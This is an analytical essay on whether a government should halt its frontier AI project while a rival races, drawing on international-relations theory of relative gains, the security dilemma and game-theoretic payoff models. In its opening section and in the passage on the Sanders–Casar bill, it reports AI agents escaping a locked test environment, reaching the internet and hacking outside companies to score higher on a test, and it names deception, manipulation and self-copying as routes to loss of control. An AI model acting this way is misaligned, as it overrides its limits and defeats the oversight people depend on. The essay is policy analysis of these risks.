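# Why a state hesitates to halt its own AI project while rivals continue

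## The argument that stopping at home helps a rival

Frontier developers are the companies and state projects that train the most capable AI models. A government might consider ordering its frontier developers to halt if it had reason to think that the leading one was close to losing control of a system. The main argument against a halt is that a foreign rival would carry on and the country that stopped would fall behind. Americans who make this argument usually have China in mind, but the reasoning applies to any two states with frontier developers of their own.

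The danger at home begins with misalignment, when an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. A misaligned system may do little harm as long as people can notice the fault and correct it, or switch the system off. Loss of control means they can no longer do so. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) mentions several ways this could happen. A system might deceive, manipulate or coerce people, or copy and improve itself beyond the reach of human intervention. The paper is about superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance at virtually all economically relevant mental work. A government would have to decide whether to halt its project before AI reached that level, based on warning signs, while people could still stop the systems.

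In 2026 the choice became practical. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, dates the change to a series of disclosures by American developers. On April 7 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos had taught itself to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. On June 4 the company reported that Claude now wrote more than 80% of its internal code, and called for a globally coordinated way to pause. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Meanwhile, the US government had started to restrict models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that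 OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged its capabilities too similar to those that had prompted the action against Anthropic. These measures restricted access to finished models, whereas a halt would stop the training of new ones.

### The five premises

People who use the argument rarely spell it out. In full it has five premises:

1. The rival would continue to develop frontier AI after the home government had stopped its own developer.
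2. The halt would shrink the home country's lead or reverse it.
3. Falling behind would seriously harm national security.
4. That harm outweighs the misalignment risk that a lone halt removes.
5. No available assurance would change the rival's conduct.

If all five hold, a government that cares about its country's security should not order the halt, even if it takes the danger at home seriously. Someone who accepts the argument can therefore be as worried about loss of control as someone who rejects it.

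A lead is how far one country's AI is ahead of another's. Analysts measure it in months of model progress or in compute, the computing power used to train and run models. If a country is eight months ahead in model progress and stops for six months while its rival continues at the same pace, it keeps a two-month lead. If it stops for a year, the rival ends up four months ahead. Leads in compute and in models can change at different rates, because developers also find ways to do more with the same chips. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour cite the researcher Andrej Karpathy's example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that may have cost around $43,000 to train and whose equivalent now costs around $73.

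The study of international relations distinguishes absolute gains from relative gains, which helps explain why a smaller lead would count as a loss. Absolute gains are what a state gains regardless of how others do, such as new medicines or higher output. Relative gains are what it gains compared with a rival. A country that halts gives up some absolute gains, namely the benefits of the models it does not train, but the security argument rests mainly on relative ones. A country could be as rich and as well armed at the end of a halt as at the start and still be in a worse position because its rival had advanced. The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, which is superiority large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others and keep that position. The third premise requires only a lasting military disadvantage.

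The word "lone" matters in the fourth premise. Roussel and colleagues treat loss of control as a threat to both the developer's country and its rival, whichever of them built the system, so a country that stops alone removes the risk from its own systems but remains exposed to the risk from its rival's. The government therefore has to weigh the harm of falling behind against only the part of the danger that stopping would remove, which may be much less than the whole.

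The fifth premise is that no assurance could persuade the rival to hold back too. An assurance consists of words, acts or inspections meant to convince a rival that one will not exploit its restraint. If an assurance could succeed, the government would no longer have to choose between stopping alone and carrying on. One obstacle is the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, so the other responds in kind. A state may build more powerful AI purely to protect itself, but its rival can see only the AI, not the motive, and builds more of its own.

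Suspicion between rivals can make even talk of slowing down look hostile. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, published in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, Qi (2026) reported that Chinese experts believed Americans who want to slow down and those who refuse to stop share an underlying aim of containing China's AI development and preserving American technological dominance.

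### Halting, pacing and the conduct of rivals

A halt stops the training of more capable models, on a government's order or under its enforcement. It doesn't have to affect the models people already use. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a mock dialogue on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander has the supporter of a pause explain that both countries would slow the training of new AIs but could keep running existing ones as planned.

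Pacing is milder than halting, because a country that paces itself keeps developing frontier AI, but more slowly than it could. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools", as quoted by Fortune, that deliberate pacing would need, and they said the world does not yet have such tools. The Decoder pointed out in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* that they did not ask for a stop or a pause.

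Stopping AI development and slowing it down are easy to confuse. Roussel and colleagues deliberately don't separate them in their mathematical model, where a state can only pause completely or race. They consider this closer to how governments decide than a sliding scale would be, and they leave a middle option, more attention to safety while development continues, for later work. In politics, the argument about China is used against both policies. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September 2026, Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, used it against slowing down. A state should lose less of its lead per month by slowing down than by stopping, though a slowdown might also last longer.

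A ban on new data centers, which some American campaigners want, would limit the growth of compute but leave training legal. Leahy and Alfour of ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, expect that companies would respond by investing in better algorithms, using their existing data centers, or building abroad.

Halting and pacing can each be unilateral (holding back alone), conditional (holding back only while a rival does) or parallel (two rivals holding back at the same time, with or without a treaty). Amodei's position on a pause is conditional. According to Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, he would support one only as part of a verifiable global freeze that includes China. Hal Brands, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, similarly argues in *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) that both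 pausing and pacing would require the United States to get serious about securing reciprocal restraint from China.

The five premises concern a country that stops unilaterally. A country that stops only on the condition that its rival does too can start again once it sees the rival racing, so how much it could lose depends on how soon it would find out.

### Who uses the argument

Each large public call for a stop has drawn a version of this argument. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Three members of a US Chamber of Commerce commission on AI replied in AEI's *Stop the AI Pause* (2023) that advocates of a "unilateral halt" fail to consider how it might erode the advantages that democracies have over authoritarian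 competitors such as China. They also cited the Soviet Union, which ignored a treaty against biological weapons during the Cold War and raced ahead with its own program. This example bears on the first and fifth premises because it concerns a rival that carried on despite a signed promise.

AEI's reply to the next call is a clearer case. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), written for the institute, lists the first signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, the broadcaster Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. Replying for AEI,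 James Pethokoukis cited evidence that the rival would continue: Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, had announced a roadmap toward superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. Pethokoukis also warned that the lead would be lost, because a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Roussel and colleagues, two of whom are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, use his reply as their example of the view they dispute.

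In September 2026 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank for science and technology policy, opposed a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. Its president, Daniel Castro, gave most of the argument's premises in one short paragraph of ITIF's statement (ITIF, 2026). "China will not stop developing advanced AI simply because the United States does," he wrote. He argued that a ban would let China gain a decisive lead in the most important general-purpose technology of the coming decades, and that it would harm American competitiveness and national security while leaving the underlying risks in place. Elsewhere he called many of the most dire risks speculative, which gives them less weight in the fourth premise's comparison. He did not discuss whether any assurance or agreement could change what China does.

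Politicians reason in the same way. Qi noted that the House speaker, Mike Johnson, rejected a moratorium that month on the ground that America would lose its competitive edge over China. AI companies reason similarly about their commercial rivals. According to Axios, the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" acknowledged that competitive pressure prevents any single lab from slowing down alone.

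### What advocates of a pause ask for

Most advocates of a pause do not propose that one country stop alone. In Alexander's mock dialogue, the supporter keeps describing a mutual and enforceable agreement with China while the opponent keeps attacking a unilateral pause, until the supporter protests, "Almost nobody wants a unilateral pause!" The supporter then cites three prominent advocates. The campaign group PauseAI says it is asking primarily for an international pause under a treaty that China also signs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of a pause, says he wants enough major powers to declare themselves willing to stop that no country loses by agreeing. David Krueger, the keynote speaker at a recent round of protests, proposed a conditional pause among company leaders, then one between the United States and China, and finally an international pause. He added that none of these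 steps involves the United States pausing unilaterally.

ControlAI goes further and makes part of the argument itself. Leahy and Alfour reject a ban on new American data centers as "unilateral disarmament", because the United States would give up the military, scientific and economic uses of compute and current AI systems while China kept them. They want international agreements that take effect only once a critical mass of states has joined. They make an exception for superintelligence, which they think countries do well to ban unilaterally because they regard it as uncontrollable and therefore a threat to any government that allows it.

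Alexander's "almost" allows for a few others. PauseAI's (2024) proposal calls for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and states that individual countries, above all the United States, can and should impose one now. The group concedes that nobody can expect a country to risk its competitive advantage for long if others do not follow, and gives this as the reason the pause has to become global. A lone halt would thus be a first step, and PauseAI sets no time limit for it.

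The bill that Castro opposed comes closest to the policy the five premises address. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on September 3, 2026, citing the summer's incidents, including a breach at OpenAI in which more than 1,000 agents reached the internet. The company took nearly two weeks to discover that breach. According to Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States, with prison terms of up to 20 years, and temporarily pause advanced AI development. It would also commit the country to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use tools such as export controls for the same purpose. The domestic pause would not wait for those agreements and would last until a new federal regulator had its safety rules and review process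 in place, regardless of what China had done by then.

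## How concern for relative position changes the value of stopping

How much a government loses by halting alone depends partly on how much it cares about losing ground to a rival that continues. In the 1980s and 1990s, scholars of international relations tried to work out when concern for relative gains strongly affects a state's decisions and when it is negligible. They focused mostly on trade and arms, but their models apply to AI with few changes.

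### Grieco's payoff function

Joseph Grieco set out the pessimistic view in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). Grieco wrote as a realist. Realists explain world politics by anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that could protect them or enforce their promises. The essay was aimed at liberal institutionalists, who accept that anarchy hinders cooperation but think international institutions can help states achieve it anyway. Grieco thought they had overlooked that a state with nobody to protect it must allow for the possibility that its partner may later become its enemy. Grieco wrote that a state's basic goal in any relationship is "to prevent others from achieving advances in their relative capabilities" (quoted in Lieshout, *Neo-institutional realism*, 1992). A state may therefore turn down a deal that would make it better off if the deal would help its partner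 more.

Grieco put this into a formula. Let a be a state's own gain from a deal, b the rival's gain, and k the state's sensitivity to the gap between them. The deal is then worth

U = a − k(b − a).

Suppose a deal brings a state 3 and its rival 5, and the state values the deal at its own gain minus k times the gap. The deal is worth 3 to the state at k = 0, 2 at k = 0.5, 1 at k = 1, and nothing at k = 1.5. At k = 2 it is worth −1, so the state refuses even though accepting would leave it richer. More generally, when a state would gain a and its rival would gain a larger amount b, the state refuses once k exceeds a/(b − a). If the state's own gain is large and the gap is small, it refuses only at a very high k.

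The value of stopping then depends on k, the weight a state gives to the gap between its own gains and a rival's. Grieco held that k is always above zero, even between allies, and that it rises as relations come closer to war. A state that fears war gives the gap more weight because a rival can turn its extra gains into weapons. k also rises when a rival could attack without losing much, since that rival has more use for an advantage.

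Gains that compound have the same effect. Fearon (1997), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, gives the example of territory, which can add to a state's military strength and so to what it can demand later. Powell (2006) adds that bargaining over such things can end in war when the shift in power is large and rapid.

A lead in AI may compound faster than a lead in territory. Developers already use their models to write much of the code for the next ones, and if each model speeds up work on its successor, a lead of a few months could widen without further effort. But copying narrows the lead. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that AI capabilities spread too quickly for anyone to hold an advantage, and notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If a gap closes that quickly,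 the leader has little time to exploit it and the follower has less reason to fear it. So k should be high for AI if a lead compounds faster than rivals can copy it, and much lower if they catch up first.

Lieshout accepted the idea of a sensitivity coefficient, k, but thought Grieco's formula made cooperation easier than Grieco intended. If a state gains 25 and its partner 60, a state with k = 0.7 values the deal at 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5 and accepts, although the partner gains more than twice as much. Lieshout's other objection matters more for a halt. Grieco compared the two partners' gains with each other and ignored what would happen to a state that refused the deal. A state facing certain destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more from it. Similarly, a government deciding whether to stop its AI project has to compare stopping with continuing to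 race, including the danger that racing brings, and not with a safe present that is no longer available.

### Cheap force, third parties and large common gains

In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), Robert Powell answered Grieco by arguing that states need not care about relative gains for their own sake. In his model, each state wants only to do well itself, but it worries about a gap because the state that gains more in one round may be able to use its advantage against the other in the next. This worry can prevent cooperation when the cost of fighting is low enough to make an attack a real option. When the cost is so high that neither side would attack, the gap has no military use and the same two states can cooperate. Grieco built k into the state's preferences, but in Powell's model it depends on circumstances, above all the cost of force.

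The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and an all-out war would be ruinous even for the winner. By Powell's reasoning, a Chinese lead in AI should therefore worry Washington less than a rival's technological lead would have worried a nineteenth-century power. Cyberattacks take much less effort and risk, though, and a state can carry them out without starting a war. Better AI reduces the effort and risk further. A government might reasonably care little about a gap in ordinary commercial uses of AI and a great deal about a gap in hacking, but the same models do both, so it can't easily let one gap grow while keeping the other closed.

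Duncan Snidal, another political scientist, used models in the early 1990s to show that relative gains matter less when there are more than two states or when the common gains are large. Suppose the earlier example also includes three states outside the deal, which gain nothing, and the first state compares itself with the average of the other four. That average gain is 1.25, less than the state's own gain of 3, so the deal improves its relative position and it accepts at any k. If it refused, it would give up its gain relative to the three states outside the deal. If there are only two states but they gain 30 and 32, the gap is still 2, but the first state refuses only if k exceeds 15.

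Snidal's point about the number of rivals helps little with AI. The two countries at the frontier measure themselves mainly against each other, and the American argument against a halt is about China specifically. His averaging would ease concern about relative position only if there were several rivals of similar strength. Large common gains are a more promising way to ease it. If both countries stand to lose a great deal from a misaligned system, holding back together brings each of them a large benefit, and a modest change in the lead might not matter by comparison. But a country that stops alone gets only part of that benefit, and its rival shares in it without giving anything up.

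In a 1993 exchange among Grieco, Powell and Snidal, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument. He thought Powell's model was constructive but said it left out other reasons why states are sensitive to gaps in gains. With AI, for example, a government may fear that a rival with better models could put pressure on it over trade or territory without attacking.

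The political scientist Steven Miller suggests in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) that the distinction between absolute and relative gains obscures more than it explains. Miller's example is the border dispute between India and China, where any land one side keeps is land the other lacks, so every settlement involves relative gains whatever the two governments care about. AI models differ from land because a model trained in California takes nothing away from a developer in Hangzhou. A lead in AI harms the side that is behind only through what the other side might do with it. Powell's question about the cost of force therefore seems a better guide to AI than Grieco's fixed coefficient.

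### Jervis and the security dilemma

A rival's intentions are central to *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978), which asks why states that are content with what they have still arm against each other. Jervis starts from the stag hunt, a trust game based on a story by Rousseau. Hunters who work together catch a stag and eat well, but if one of them runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. If AI development is a stag hunt, each country would most like both to hold back. Its second choice is to race while the other holds back, its third is for both to race, and its last is to hold back alone. In a prisoner's dilemma the first two choices are swapped, so each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Even in the stag hunt a country may race, because it can't be sure that the other understands the situation or will stick to its choice.

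Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited, of holding back alone, drives the security dilemma more than anything else. The strength of this fear depends on how much harm exploitation would do. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does and then respond. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could wait for an aggressor to reveal itself before acting, while Austria, surrounded by strong powers, would have been in grave danger by then. Americans disagreed about how much danger they could withstand when they debated the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash program believed that the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, whereas supporters thought that falling behind would almost certainly be catastrophic. A country with a comfortable lead in AI is in something like Britain's position, since it could stop,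 watch and start again. A country that is level with its rival, or unsure whether it is ahead, is more like Austria.

Jervis also describes a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. The memorandum compared Britain building alone, Russia building alone and both building. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off, but if only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off, so the analysis favored building. Jervis points out that omitting the possibility that neither country would build strongly biased the analysis. People who use the argument about China without its fifth premise, that no assurance would change the rival's conduct, leave out mutual restraint too.

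Two conditions determine how severe the security dilemma is. One is whether offense or defense has the advantage. Jervis divides this into a question about money (does it take more or less than a dollar of defense to offset a dollar of attacking forces?) and a question about timing (is it better to strike first or to absorb a blow?). If defense is cheaper, a state can answer its rival's build-up with a smaller one, the rival's answer to that is smaller again, and the race dies down. The other condition is whether anyone can tell offensive from defensive preparations. If they can, a state can protect itself without frightening others, states with peaceful aims can recognize one another, and an attacker gives itself away by the weapons it builds. Jervis combined the two conditions into four possible worlds:

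| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offense and defense look alike** | The most dangerous world: arms races are likely and peaceful states behave like aggressors | The dilemma persists, but states can often find policies that leave both secure |
| **Offense and defense look different** | No dilemma, but attack is still possible; states get warning of it | The safest world |

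Leaders' beliefs about a technology matter as much as the technology itself. Before 1914, trenches and machine guns gave defense an overwhelming advantage, but European governments thought offense had a big advantage and acted as if they lived in the most dangerous world. Jervis thought Europe could have been in the safest world if its leaders had understood their weapons.

### Offense and defense in frontier AI

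Offensive AI is very hard to tell from defensive AI. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga, whom Jervis quotes, said that whether any weapon is offensive or defensive depends on "which end of it you are looking at". The same AI model can help a chemist, write a company's software, and search for weaknesses in a rival's network or its owner's. Claude Mythos's skill at finding security flaws is equally useful for repairing software and for breaking into it.

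Jervis thought this was too pessimistic for many weapons. A fort can't occupy foreign land, and Russia built its railways to a wider gauge than its neighbors did, which made an invasion harder to supply. Such tests mostly depend on mobility and range, and software isn't limited in these ways. Developers can copy a model to anywhere that has the chips to run it, and what it is used for depends on its instructions. This also removes much of the warning that Jervis counted on, because a state that has built a capable model for commerce and research already has most of what it needs to use that model in an attack.

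Some AI-related work resembles fortification. Repairing known flaws, isolating important networks and checking for intruders protect a country without giving it new means of attack. A state that halts training could continue this work with the models it has. But fortifications do not always reassure neighbors. Jervis recalls that in 1936 the German foreign minister expected Germany's western fortifications to make Central European countries reconsider their foreign policies, because France would no longer be able to enter Germany to help them. A country with very secure networks may likewise feel freer to attack other countries' networks.

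Whether AI favors attackers or defenders is less clear. In cyberspace, an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, while a defender has to find the flaws and repair every affected machine. But defenders can examine their own source code before they release it, and attackers often can't. The timing of attacks, which Jervis also asked about, is more worrying. An attacker can use an undisclosed flaw only until someone fixes it, so faster repairs with AI also give attackers a reason to strike early. Jervis saw the same pressure with missiles and bombers that an enemy could destroy on the ground.

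In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly human breadth of ability), Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) discuss a related balance between defense and misuse for models whose weights anyone can download. They argue that open weights let outside researchers test a model and build defenses against its misuse, and that widespread use reveals failures a single company would not see. They concede that open weights may also make the worst cases of deliberate misuse worse. They consider the net effect an empirical question, but expect defense to outweigh misuse because most users act in good faith. They mainly address misuse by individuals and say less about governments, which can keep the flaws they discover secret.

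Outside cyberspace, nuclear weapons encourage caution. Jervis argued that deterrence has much the same effect as an advantage for defense, because an attacker would be destroyed in retaliation. As long as both countries can retaliate, better AI does not make a major war attractive, unless it gives one of them a decisive strategic advantage.

Frontier AI therefore belongs in the top row of the table, but its column is uncertain. A government that builds more AI for protection will therefore probably look threatening to its rival. A halt is also a weaker signal than it would be with tanks or missiles, because the rival would see that training had stopped but not what the government was doing with the models it already had.

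### The rivalry coefficient

Catalini and colleagues put the race between countries into a payoff function that closely resembles Grieco's. Most of their paper is about economics, and in particular about how AI agents come to do more work than people have time to check. In a short passage on geopolitics they write a country's security as

security = own capability − ψ × rival's capability,

where the Greek letter ψ (psi) is a rivalry coefficient greater than zero. They conclude that a country that pauses alone to make its AI safer loses relative security if its opponent keeps racing. If safety work slows progress, each country will cut it toward the minimum it can get away with, and both end up with less safety than would be best for the world. They describe this as a prisoner's dilemma. They explain the choice by timing: defeat by a stronger rival is an immediate risk, misalignment a prospective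 one.

The security a country loses by pausing alone does not depend on ψ, the weight it places on its rival's capability. Suppose a country's security equals its own capability minus ψ times its rival's. Both countries start with a capability of 100, and each gains 20 if it continues. With ψ = 0.5, a country that races alongside its rival has a security of 120 − 60 = 60, and one that pauses alone has 100 − 60 = 40. With ψ = 1.5, the figures are −60 and −80. Pausing alone lowers security by 20 in both cases, which is the capability the country did not build. The rival's progress lowers the country's security by the same amount whether or not it pauses, because the country controls only its own capability. The result therefore holds even for a country that is indifferent to its rival (ψ = 0).

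The coefficient ψ does affect what the two countries could achieve together. When ψ = 0.5, a joint pause gives each a security of 50, less than the 60 they get by racing. Judged by the security function alone, they would be right to race, and there is no dilemma. When ψ = 1.5, a joint pause leaves each at −50, which is better than the −60 they get by racing, so the situation becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The dividing line is ψ = 1. Below it, calling the situation a prisoner's dilemma depends on the cost of misalignment, which Catalini and colleagues discuss but leave out of the security function.

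Few states are likely to have a ψ above 1. Grieco's formula equals (1 + k)a − kb, and dividing it by 1 + k gives a − [k/(1 + k)]b. A state with k = 1 thus behaves like one with ψ = 0.5, and ψ stays below 1 however large k becomes. A coefficient above 1 would describe a government willing to give up some of its own capability to reduce its rival's by the same amount. Governments sometimes do this in wartime, but it is a stronger assumption than ordinary concern about falling behind.

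### A loss that both sides share

Loss of control fits awkwardly into all these formulas because it could hurt both countries without either gaining on the other. Grieco's function can show how this affects the decision to stop.

Suppose that each country's further progress is worth 2 to it, and that the home country causes an expected harm of 5 if it continues. The risk from the rival's systems is the same either way, so it doesn't affect the comparison. If the harm would fall on the home country alone, continuing leaves it with 2 − 5 = −3 and stopping leaves it with 0, while the rival has 2 in both cases. Stopping is better at every value of k, because an accident would also put the home country further behind.

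If the harm of 5 falls on both countries, continuing leaves each with −3. There is no gap between them, so the home country values this outcome at −3 whatever k is. Stopping leaves it with 0 and its rival with 2, which it values at −2k. It therefore stops if k is below 1.5 and continues if k is above 1.5. In general, a government stops only if the shared harm is greater than (1 + k) times the value of the progress it would give up. Concern for relative position increases the loss from stopping but not the weight given to the shared harm, because a disaster that hits both countries equally does not change who is ahead.

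A government preoccupied with its rival might reason this way, but as advice the reasoning has a serious weakness. Grieco's states watch the gap because they want to survive among other armed states. If people permanently lost control of AI, being level with China or the United States would protect nobody, and the reason for caring about the gap would be gone. In Lieshout's example of the alliance, a state accepts an arrangement that favors its partner because it expects to be destroyed otherwise. A misaligned AI could take the place of the common enemy, but only for a government that thinks the danger is real and that stopping its own project would remove enough of it.

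## When stopping alone is rational if a rival continues

A government cannot choose its rival's policy, so it can only work out its own best choice if the rival halts and its best choice if the rival races. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, does this by assigning a payoff to each combination of choices. The game below uses invented payoffs. Nobody has measured the real ones, but even rough figures show which quantities the decision depends on.

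### A game between two states

Two states each decide once, at the same time, whether to halt or to race toward superintelligence. A state that gets there first without an accident has a safe win, worth 1. Its rival has a safe loss, worth 0.2, because it shares some of the benefits but ends up in a weaker position. If both halt, neither gets ahead and each receives 0.6, halfway between a safe win and a safe loss. If either state loses control of its AI, both suffer a catastrophe, worth −C. If C is 5, a catastrophe is as bad as five safe wins are good.

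The chance of catastrophe is 15% if both race and 10% if only one does. A state that races alone wins if nothing goes wrong, and two racers have even odds. This gives four payoffs:

- If both halt, each state gets 0.6.
- If both race, they avoid catastrophe 85% of the time, and each can then expect 0.6 (half of 1 plus half of 0.2). The payoff is 0.85 × 0.6 − 0.15C = 0.51 − 0.15C.
- A state that halts while its rival races gets 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1C = 0.18 − 0.1C.
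- A state that races while its rival halts gets 0.9 × 1 − 0.1C = 0.9 − 0.1C.

If the rival halts, the home state gets 0.6 by halting and 0.9 − 0.1C by racing, so halting is better once C exceeds 3. If the rival races, the home state gives up 0.33 (0.51 − 0.18) by halting but lowers the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, which is worth 0.05C, so halting is better once C exceeds 6.6.

| Outcome for the home state | C = 2 | C = 5 | C = 8 |
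|---|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| It races alone | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Both race | 0.21 | −0.24 | −0.69 |
| It halts alone | −0.02 | −0.32 | −0.62 |

Below C = 3, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and racing is best whatever the rival does. Between 3 and 6.6, it is a trust game, and each state does best by doing what the other does. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the real race is a trust game. Above 6.6, halting is best whatever the rival does.

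To see how grave these values are, suppose a government must choose between a joint halt and a gamble that ends in either a safe win or a catastrophe. A government with C = 3 would refuse the gamble if the chance of catastrophe were above 10%, and one with C = 6.6 would refuse it above about 5%. Someone who expects loss of control to end in human extinction might put C far higher.

The threshold for halting alone also depends on the value of a safe loss. It drops from 6.6 to 3.75 if losing safely is worth 0.5 instead of 0.2, and rises to 18 if losing means subjugation and is worth −1.

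### A state's own share of the risk

In this game, a joint halt removes all 15 points of risk, while a lone halt removes only the 5 points that the home state adds by racing and leaves the rival's 10. A state that halts alone also gives up its chance of winning. In a joint halt, the rival gives up the same chance, which offsets the loss. A government must therefore consider catastrophe much worse to stop alone than to keep to a joint halt.

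The result depends heavily on those 5 points. In the next table, the risk when both race stays at 15%, but the amount a lone halt removes varies.

| Points removed by a lone halt | Halts if the rival halts, when C is above | Halts even if the rival races, when C is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 | never |
| 1 | 1.9 | 33.8 |
| 2.5 | 2.2 | 13.4 |
| 5 | 3 | 6.6 |
| 7.5 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 7 | 3.2 |

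If the state's share falls from 5 points to 1, the threshold for stopping alone rises fivefold. At 7.5 points, where each racer adds half of the danger, the two thresholds are equal and the trust game disappears. With a share of 10 points and C between 3.2 and 7, each state wants to do the opposite of the other, which game theorists call a game of chicken. Two racers together are so dangerous that one should stop, but a single racer is safe enough that each state would rather the other stopped.

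The total risk matters much less. If the chance of catastrophe is 30% when both race and 25% when one does, a lone halt still removes 5 points, and the threshold is 5.4 instead of 6.6. A government deciding whether to stop alone therefore needs to know how dangerous its own project is, and it learns little from evidence that AI in general is dangerous. Suppose warning signs at home suggest that its project adds 20 points of risk, while the rival racing alone creates only 5. Halting alone is then better once C exceeds 1.3. The case for a lone halt is strongest when a government's own developer is close to losing control and the rival's is not, which is also when the government would most likely consider one.

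A halt may remove only part of the danger a project contributes, because the models it has already built remain in use. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the danger of using a model of a given capability from the danger of training a stronger one. In Gan's model, a pause ends the danger from training at once, but the danger from use declines only as safety research makes progress.

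A state's halt may remove more than the risk from its own project if the rival feels less pressure and slows down too. Gan's model, which concerns companies, includes this response. In its main scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much compute goes to research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. If only one lab keeps to the rule's pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the risk falls by much less. These figures aren't a forecast, and the rivals' response depends on how the model divides the prize. Still, Gan's result suggests that a country should not count on its halt to slow a rival much.

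#### When the share is zero or negative

Some models leave no room for a rational lone halt because they set the state's own share of the danger at zero when its rival continues. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organization RAND, models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. One of the countries is certain to build AGI. The first to build it receives A and the other receives B. If only one country accelerates, the other has a chance x of being first, where x is less than half. If one or both accelerate, each country bears an expected cost c for the added danger.

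Accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, a gain worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is larger than the expected cost c, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, the race is a trust game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. With A = 1, B = 0.2 and x = 0.25, the gain is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, so the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma once c exceeds 0.2. If the risk of catastrophe is 15%, this happens when C is above about 1.3.

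But if the rival accelerates, a country suffers c whatever it does, so it should accelerate too, no matter how large c is. This follows from the assumption that one accelerating country creates the full danger. Abraham and colleagues list that assumption among their limitations and note that the game would change if two accelerating countries created more risk than one. Their conclusion that a country never benefits from being cautious alone depends on this assumption, so it cannot settle whether a country would benefit from a real halt. The cautious country in their model also keeps building AGI, so its policy is closer to pacing than to a halt.

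Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a similar result about deployment. A state that deploys AGI first pays an investment cost I, and gets the prize V if the system is aligned, which happens with probability π. A state that waits gets nothing if its rival succeeds. Both suffer the damage D if the system is misaligned, whoever deployed it. Because the term (1 − π)D appears in both payoffs and cancels, the size of the disaster doesn't affect the choice, and deploying beats waiting whenever V exceeds I/π.

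The result is what Tan calls a "suicide region", where a state deploys AGI even though it expects to lose by doing so. If π is 0.85, I is 0.1 and D is 10, deploying beats following a rival once V exceeds about 0.12, but its expected result is positive only once V exceeds about 1.9. Between those values, each state would deploy to avoid being second and would expect to end up worse off than if nobody had deployed. A larger D widens this range by raising only the upper limit.

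Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power that refrains from attacking avoids the war, so the prospect of more destruction makes it more cautious, but a state that refrains from deploying AGI is still exposed to its rival's system. The cancellation is exact only if the danger is the same whichever state deploys and whenever it does so. In Tan's model, π rises with the time spent on safety research, so a rival that took longer because nobody was chasing it would deploy a safer system. The comparison also assumes that the rival is about to deploy. Tan acknowledges this in explaining the difference from Abraham and colleagues, who consider a choice made before the race begins, whereas Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given.

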